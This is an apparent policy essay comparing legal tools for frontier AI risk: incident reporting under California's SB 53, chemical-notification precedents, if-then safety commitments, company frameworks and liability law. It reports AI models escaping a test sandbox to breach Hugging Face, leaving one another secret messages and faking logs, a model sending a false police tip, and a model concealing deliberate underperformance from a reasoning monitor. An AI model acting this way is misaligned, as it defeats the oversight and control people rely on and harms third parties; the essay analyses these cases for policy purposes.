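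The penalties differ by much more than the table suggests. Suppose a company thinks that reporting an incident would cost it $5 million in lost business, and that it has a one-in-five chance of getting caught if it keeps quiet for 90 days. Under SB 53, if a court treats the silence as one violation, the expected penalty is at most $200,000, so hiding the incident is cheaper than reporting it. Under the FRONTIER Act, where each day counts separately, the expected penalty could reach $18 million. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, but hiding the incident in this example would have been cheaper even under the higher maximum.

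Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives New York's figures and adds that private individuals cannot sue under the act. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, and only from large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue still has to report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to it.

Employees are often the only people who know what a company left out of a report. SB 53 protects employees who work on risk if they raise concerns about a catastrophic danger. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to it. The developer must then prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, and must do so by clear and convincing evidence, the heaviest burden of proof the law places on developers.

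### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and an early complaint was that developers could satisfy it by writing very little. Bullock wrote in July that xAI met the law with a cursory framework. A developer must follow whatever framework it publishes, so a detailed one also gives the attorney general more promises to enforce.

In February, for example, Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the allegation. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to show what the framework promised and that the company failed to do it. Any vagueness in the framework would help the company that wrote it.

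The July breach of Hugging Face was a much harder test of the reporting rules. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment without internet access and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later.

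California did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Three of the four categories require physical injury or a catastrophe, and neither had occurred. It was debatable whether the fourth, deception, applied. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED described the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena doubted that the exclusion applied, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment. They thought the hardest thing to show was that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

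In July, they also could not tell from public information whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Later that summer, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation which, as Mission Local recounts, found that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The faked logs are strong evidence of deception, but they came to light after the official had told legislators that no report was due. Arnold and Llerena had identified the flaw in the trigger: incident reports should produce the facts needed to judge an incident, but under these laws someone has to know those facts before a report is due.

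The voluntary investigation also had limits. OpenAI confined it to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. A regulator with a right to the full record could have examined both, but without one, OpenAI could choose what the investigation covered.

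Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and none of the breakouts triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Other developers have not publicly reported anything comparable. That may mean their models stayed contained, or that the developers missed an escape or did not disclose one.

Even a strict reporting deadline cannot prevent long delays if the clock starts only when the developer notices the incident. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip did little harm because the site had marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called unacceptable, according to the Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). A 72-hour clock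 that started when the company discovered the tip would not have begun for most of those two months. A law can prevent this by also requiring developers to monitor what their models do, and by starting the clock when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident.

No incident report or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public. Because of the confidentiality rules, outsiders cannot tell whether companies have filed reports. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended wider incident reporting, along with state safety standards and other powers that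 go well beyond notification.

A wider definition would be easy to write. Arnold and Llerena suggest covering events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a security failure. They would require rapid notice only for the most severe events and accept slower deadlines and periodic reports for most of the others. The office would receive many trivial reports, which would burden a small staff, but learning about autonomous break-ins only when companies choose to announce them would be much worse.

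### Fifty years of notice for chemicals

American chemicals law is the longest-running test of notification with a waiting period. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The original act required the company to hand over the safety data it had, but not to produce new data. If the EPA did not act within the 90 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start production.

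The agency could order tests, but generally only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would produce a lot of it and people would be substantially exposed to it. It therefore often needed evidence of risk before it could make companies test for it. A federal appeals court eased the problem in 1988 by ruling that a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspicion was enough, but the agency still had to issue a formal regulation to require tests.

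The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15 percent of notices included any health or safety test data. Companies had a reason not to test, since a company that ran no tests had no worrying results to submit. Where data were missing, the EPA predicted a chemical's toxicity from that of similar molecules. It had reviewed 32,000 new chemicals by then and acted to reduce the risks of roughly 3,500 of them, so the notices did some good.

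It did far less about older chemicals. About 62,000 were already on the market when reviews began in 1979, and by 2005 the agency had required tests on fewer than 200 of them. The best-known failure was asbestos, which the agency spent ten years working on before banning most products containing it in 1989. In 1991, a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to deal with the risk, as the act required. Montana's Right to Compute Act imposes a similar burden. The agency did not ban another existing chemical under the same power until Congress changed the law.

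In 2016, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to require the Environmental Protection Agency to make a finding on the risk of every new chemical before a company can produce it. The agency can now order tests without first showing that there is a risk, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome way of regulating a chemical. Before the amendment, a company could start production if the agency hadn't acted by the deadline. Now the agency must refund the company's fee if it misses the deadline, but the company still can't start until the agency makes its finding.

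That shifted the burden of agency delays from the public to manufacturers and their customers. In *New Chemicals Program* (2023), GAO found that the agency typically finished reviews within 90 days less than 10 percent of the time between 2017 and 2022. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, complained that the delays kept useful products off the American market, including some that would have replaced more hazardous ones. Its members have an interest in faster approval, but the council is right about the replacements, because delaying a safer chemical prolongs the use of the older one.

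Europe places more of the burden of production on companies. Under the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, known as REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data, under the rule "no data, no market". Larger tonnages require more data. REACH extended the rule to older chemicals in stages that ended in 2018. A company can generally start making or importing a substance three weeks after submitting its registration unless the European Chemicals Agency objects. REACH requires more evidence than the American act of 1976 did, with a shorter wait. But the agency initially checks only that the file is complete, and companies have taken advantage of this. In 2018, it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the registrations it examined closely, though it had chosen many of them because it suspected gaps.

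### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

The American record gives good reason not to let a developer proceed merely because an agency was too busy to respond, and not to make officials prove a risk before they can order tests. Some of its other lessons apply less well to AI.

A chemical usually does most of its harm after a company produces it in quantity, so the American act exempts small amounts used only for research. The same exemption for AI would have excused OpenAI from giving notice of the models that attacked Hugging Face, since at least one was unreleased and the attack took place during a test. A notification duty for AI therefore has to cover internal use as well as planned releases.

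Chemists also have standard tests and decades of data on similar molecules, so an official can make a reasonable guess about a chemical even when the company submits nothing. An official who receives an empty report on a frontier model has less evidence to work from, because a new model's abilities can differ from its predecessor's in ways that nobody predicted. A duty to run specified tests is therefore even more important for AI than for chemicals.

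An AI regulator would have far fewer reports to review than the EPA, which receives hundreds of notices a year. The projection Maldonado cited was for only about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP in total by 2027. An office with a few dozen capable people could read every report carefully, at least for now, and so avoid a backlog as bad as the EPA's.

But delay costs more in AI than in chemicals. A new chemical may sell for decades, so a three-month wait makes little difference to its total value. A frontier model may be among the best available for less than a year. In the invented release, a three-month wait would cost $100 million if the model was safe, while withholding it altogether would cost $400 million. Imposing the wait on every model that passed the test would have an expected cost of about $88 million. That is more than the $80 million of expected harm remaining from models that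 pass, so the wait would not be worth it even if officials caught every remaining danger.

A flagged model, by contrast, should be held back anyway while someone investigates. A drafter could therefore require test results from every developer before release, but start a waiting period only when the results are bad or missing. Most developers would face no delay, and officials could act before the most worrying models were released. The law would have to specify the tests and define a bad result in advance; otherwise, developers would decide both themselves.

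## If-then commitments: settling the response before the evidence arrives

An if-then commitment defines a bad test result in advance and requires the developer, if that result occurs, to apply stated safeguards or delay the model until those safeguards are ready. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators can impose them. Karnofsky (2024) set out the design in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He had helped develop the idea with METR in 2023. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

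Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagined a person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The commitment applies if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, such as more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. The developer may then release the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It must also store the model securely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. If it can't do both, it must not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

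The developer also has to test often enough to notice the capability in time. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would compare people trying to build and release a weapon with the model's help to a group trying without it. Developers instead use easier substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless pathogen or written questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may lack it too. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, which would require the safeguards once tests suggest the capability is near.

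Under this design, nobody has to prove today that AI is dangerous, and a developer whose models are far from the capability has to do little more than run the tests. Once a model has the capability, the developer must show that its safeguards are adequate or delay the model. Karnofsky thought this could appeal both to people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and to people who doubt they will ever arrive. The compromise lasts only if the two groups can agree on when a model has the capability.

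### Demonstrated, or not ruled out

The most important choice in the wording is whether safeguards are required when tests show that a model has the capability or when tests fail to rule it out. This works like assigning the burden of persuasion. If showing the capability and ruling it out both require 90 percent confidence, a model that is between 10 and 90 percent likely to have the capability needs safeguards only under the second wording. The model with the inconclusive biology tests would very likely be in that range.

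The evidence about many real models is ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk from such a model is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

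The right wording depends on how much the response costs. In the invented release, withholding the model is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 1.96 percent. Safeguards that cost $20 million, prevented nine-tenths of the harm and left the model on the market would be worth adding at any probability above about 0.1 percent. It therefore makes sense to require cheap safeguards whenever tests can't rule a capability out, and to ask for stronger evidence before requiring a long halt.

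Taken literally, though, "cannot be ruled out" could cover every model. Karnofsky accepted that completely ruling out a dangerous capability will probably never be possible. A usable rule has to specify what evidence is enough. Otherwise, it becomes a requirement to prove safety, which Wasil's critics called a ban.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows one way to do this. OpenAI used four tests to assess whether its new model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It set a score for each test, mostly based on how human experts performed. Because safety training makes the model refuse some questions, OpenAI also calculated scores that counted refusals as correct.

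| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in experts' own protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two thresholds on its actual answers and three after the adjustment for refusals. The adjustment makes sense because a user who got past the safety training might get the answers. Without it, a developer could make a model look less capable by training it to refuse the test questions. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as having the capability, but said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

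### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required this. The policy's safety levels were modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had to adopt a higher level if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

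Anthropic could do so without a long delay because it had prepared. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but the company began work on the safeguards because later models were more likely to need them. Anthropic announced at the time that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, was under the lower ASL-2 standard.

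ASL-2 had relied on training models to refuse dangerous requests and on defences against opportunistic theft. For ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful classifiers that check afterwards for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). It exempted some users from the blocking. The security measures had to withstand sophisticated attackers other than governments. Anthropic paid for the measures, and some researchers without an exemption probably had harmless questions blocked, to protect the public against a capability that nobody had demonstrated.

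This case was easy in one respect, because the safeguards existed and Anthropic could bear the burden they placed on its operations, which it later described as reasonable. A commitment is harder to keep when no adequate safeguard exists, because the company must then stop while its competitors continue.

### What happened to the promises to stop

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, before it reached that point. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

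Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 2026, keeps the ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons. It is less strict about models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models against even well-resourced attackers, but it commits itself only to protections that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more kinds of use. It promises to follow its industry recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

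Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act, and the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

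An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded such promises were worthless. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it could have foreseen competition in 2023. A promise gives the public little assurance if a company can withdraw it when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage.

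The change also altered the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to satisfy itself that the required safeguards were in place or else pause. The new policy requires it to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and on whether the benefits justify them, with outside review in some circumstances. For the more dangerous capabilities, that is closer to a duty to notify. Yet the same document recommends a stricter rule for all developers than Anthropic will accept alone, under which third parties would decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

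OpenAI revised its framework but retained a commitment to stop development. Under the original framework, as Karnofsky described it, the company could continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower on a scale that ended in "critical". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development as well as after release.

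Much here depends on the words "sufficiently minimize". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objected that they would suit any dangerous capability and so set no real standard. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision after an internal safety group gives its recommendation.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protections. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Such a clause makes sense because withholding a capability prevents less harm when attackers can get it elsewhere. But if every company needs only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one,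 standards can fall across the industry.

Google DeepMind's commitment was looser from the start. Its 2024 framework let it respond to missing safeguards by pausing or by adding measures such as more precise early warning tests, and the company chose safeguards case by case. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that a later version paired dangerous capabilities with recommended levels of security, but described safeguards for release only as measures the company "may include". They scored its commitment to halt development at no more than 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for OpenAI and for Anthropic's old policy. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

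### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Two researchers gave each company an initial score from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, and two others checked the scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

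Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best available practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so most could have done much better without developing new practices.

The totals need careful interpretation because the researchers chose a demanding benchmark from much older industries and graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. A company could earn credit for a clear threshold even if it was too high to be useful. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 revision.

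Some individual findings matter more than the ranking. Most companies did not commit to testing on a regular schedule, so they could miss the moment when a model crossed a threshold. Only Anthropic specified the testing interval in both time and added computing power. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards on release, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Even if outsiders knew that a model had reached a threshold, they therefore could not tell whether the company had done what it promised.

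### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's promise to halt faced its first real test with GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

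On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Without waiting for a firm finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were ready.

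OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored. The if-then commitment was responsible for only some of these measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later explained that the two-week pause had followed the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra was not involved.

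OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the rating and the safeguards.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on the meaning of "halt". The company stopped the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the rest. If those requirements were the Critical standard that the framework called for, OpenAI was entitled to continue once it had specified them. But the company had said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, and no new version appears to have come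 out before Astra did. OpenAI took the danger seriously and accepted a delay, but it was still working out what Critical required when it had a Critical model waiting for release. An if-then commitment is supposed to settle that question earlier, when less money depends on the answer.

The evidence on whether the safeguards were adequate was mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tasks designed to provoke attacks on the surrounding security systems, Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

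On the other hand, the system card reports that Astra was much better than Sol at hiding its intentions when told to. In one test, OpenAI instructed the models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but less than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI also reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute found abilities that could let Astra evade monitoring. For example, Astra obeyed constraints on its written reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra actually evaded monitors, and it could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. Because the framework sets no acceptable rate for any of these measures, OpenAI could have reached either its actual conclusion or the opposite one without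 contradicting anything it had written.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. People defending computer systems had to wait for wider access to the most useful features, while everyone else faced the risk that the safeguards would fail.

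### From company promise to legal duty

Legislators have begun to give these promises legal force. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A developer covered by either now runs a risk if it ignores its own framework, but it still decides, within broad limits, which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards are good enough.

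Enforcement also moves the burden of proof from the developer to the state, because California's attorney general has to prove that a developer broke a promise in its framework. If the promise was to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the state would have to prove that the company's judgment of what was sufficient fell short of a standard the company never defined. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

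A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document it files. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match California and EU law, and said that its internal practices go beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Separate documents are sensible for a company with many regulators, but they may make the stricter promises harder to enforce. A developer can also amend its framework without anyone's permission, though SB 53 requires it to publish a materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification.

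Critics conclude that a developer should not be allowed to write its own threshold, because it can move the threshold when a model gets close. The clearest example is xAI, whose draft framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber capability, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. More broadly, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that companies should act as if they had made the commitments a careful person would have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI systems appeared to deceive people. Models have since done that, so the post argues that companies should pause now.

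The usual reply is that thresholds written into a statute would age badly. Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived within a year or two. In a later article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that releasing imperfect risk management early and improving it through use might be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough. The hypothetical promise from 2020 shows how a threshold can age badly. Deception in a laboratory test can be a serious warning, but it is a very broad reason to stop all development, and someone making that promise in 2020 could not have known which kinds of deception would matter.

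OpenAI's biology tests provide better evidence for the reply. By September 2026, the company was considering retiring two of its four tests for High capability because they had become too easy, and it was replacing two of its three tests for Critical. A 2025 statute naming those tests would already have needed amending. But the capability they were meant to detect, helping a novice create a known biological weapon, is as dangerous as when OpenAI first described it.

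A legislature could therefore list a few dangerous capabilities in the statute and require safeguards when the specified tests cannot rule one out. An agency could update the list of tests. Developers could still propose their own safeguards, but they would have to state a measurable target before testing the model and show the agency that they had met it. To weaken a target, a developer would have to give notice and reasons in advance, and the old target would still apply to any model it had already begun to train.

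In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments. But he expected voluntary ones to fail eventually under commercial pressure, and he wanted regulation stricter than companies would choose. The case for waiting has since weakened. Anthropic has shown that safeguards can be ready before anyone proves they are needed, and has also explained why it will not promise to stop if its competitors don't. A law that bound every frontier developer in a country would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping, though developers abroad could continue.

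## Duties of care: judging the developer after the harm

A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. It does not depend on a list of dangerous capabilities or required safeguards. Instead, a court decides what was reasonable, usually after the harm has happened. The developer doesn't need permission to release a model or have to prove anything beforehand, but it may have to pay damages later.

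Injured people usually enforce this duty by suing for negligence. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The victim normally has to prove that each of four things is more likely than not: the developer owed the victim a duty to take care, the developer breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

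A developer may not even owe a duty of care, because courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. The survivors of a biological attack would not face this problem, but the victims of a cyberattack that only cost them money might. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

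### How much care is enough

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent when:

B < PL

If the precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side should include only the expected harm it prevents. In the invented release, the $10 million test would prevent $320 million of expected harm, lowering it from $400 million to $80 million. Its burden is about $49 million, including the value lost when it wrongly flags safe models. A developer that skipped the test was therefore careless by a wide margin.

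A developer that ran the test and released the model after a pass was careful, because the remaining expected harm of about $90 million is far below the value people would lose without the model. If the model then turns out to be dangerous, the developer does not have to compensate the victims. This protection from liability gives the developer a strong reason to test, as the safe harbour for certified developers would.

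Courts will seldom have such figures, and American judges often look to an industry's customs and standards instead. But following custom does not always amount to reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 ruling that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though going without one was common practice. A radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already carry legal weight for the same reason.

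That is plausible for precautions that most experts accept. For newer risks there may be no standard to cite, and with so few companies at the frontier, industry custom is whatever those companies do. If a jury had been asked whether OpenAI's safeguards for Astra were reasonable, it would have had no accepted rate of successful jailbreaks to compare them with.

### When the victim cannot prove the cause

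A victim can prove that a developer was careless and still lose on causation. Suppose a terrorist used a chatbot to plan an attack, and investigators can narrow the source to three companies' models, each equally likely. The chance that any given company's model was used is one in three, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard, so the victims lose all three cases. They bear the whole loss even though one of the three models helped the attacker.

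The victims must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. If the $10 million test caught only 40 percent of dangerous models, it would still prevent $160 million of expected harm and be well worth running. But a developer that skipped it could reply that the test would probably have missed the danger. Under the ordinary rule, that defence succeeds, so the developer would have no financial reason to run the test. Courts have relaxed these rules in a few kinds of case, but a drafter can't count on them to do so for AI.

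The best-known suits against chatbot developers are easier in this respect, because there are records of what the chatbot told the user. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of a group of cases about harm to teenagers. The parties agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, so there was no verdict on whether the company had been careless. Ramakrishnan also lists suits against OpenAI, including seven filed on one day in November 2025. A complaint from that December alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusions about his mother before he killed her.

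Those suits may help to establish what care a developer owes its users. They help less with a mass attack, where the harm is directly caused by a criminal who may have destroyed the records. California bars defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the developer's connection to the harm.

### Strict liability

Lawmakers who think this asks too much of victims can remove the element of breach. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, favours this rule because developers don't pay for the risks they impose on other people. He thinks it would be easier for courts, which would no longer have to decide what care a highly technical activity requires. It would also reward research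 into new safeguards, whereas under negligence a company can stop once it has adopted the established ones.

Ramakrishnan objects that general strict liability would cover far too much. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into someone's crypto wallet. It seems wrong to make the developer pay merely because its model taught well. A developer facing such liability might withhold useful abilities, as the invented developer would if it had to pay for all the harm but received only a quarter of the benefit.

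Weil's answer is to subsidise the benefits directly instead of letting developers impose their risks on third parties. In principle that is the better policy, but it requires a government to identify the useful models and pay for them. A narrower rule, such as strict liability only for a short list of catastrophic harms, would avoid the problem in the programming example, but victims would still have to prove causation.

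### Presumptions and disclosure in the EU

The European Union has combined strict liability with two other ways of easing the victim's burden. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, including software (Article 4(1)). A victim does not have to prove carelessness, but must still prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them (Article 10(1)). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7).

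Under Article 9, a victim who has shown that their claim is plausible can ask the court to make the developer disclose the evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The directive also contains five presumptions, which the developer may rebut under Article 10(5).

| Fact that triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | 10(2)(a) |
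| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this harm | A defect | 10(2)(b) |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | 10(2)(c) |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | 10(3) |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | 10(4) |

The rule on disclosure matters most for frontier models, because developers hold nearly all the evidence. If a company withholds its test results, the victim no longer has to prove a defect. The court presumes one, and the company has to disprove it. A company that never ran the tests has no results to withhold, so the presumption works best alongside a duty to test, such as the one in Article 55 of the AI Act.

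Article 10(4) still requires the victim to show that the defect or causal link is likely. That standard is easier to meet in countries whose courts normally demand something closer to certainty, but it would not help the victims with three equally likely suspects. The presumption from an obvious malfunction would cover a model that urges a user to commit suicide, but it may not cover one that answers a terrorist's well-disguised question, because that model may look as if it is working normally.

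Some earlier rulings took a similar approach. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's highest court allowed judges to treat a pacemaker as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The same reasoning should apply well to AI, since every copy of a model has the same weights.

Several limits on the directive would matter in a catastrophe. Only natural persons can claim, and Article 6 excludes property used solely for professional purposes, so a power company could not recover the cost of its wrecked turbines. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence could cover a model that broke out of an internal test. Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer also escapes liability by proving that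 no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. That is a serious gap for models whose abilities surprise experts, though a company that still controls its model after release must keep up with new knowledge.

Article 13(1) is more favourable to victims of misuse. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the developer's liability. But victims would still have to persuade a court that weak safeguards made the model defective.

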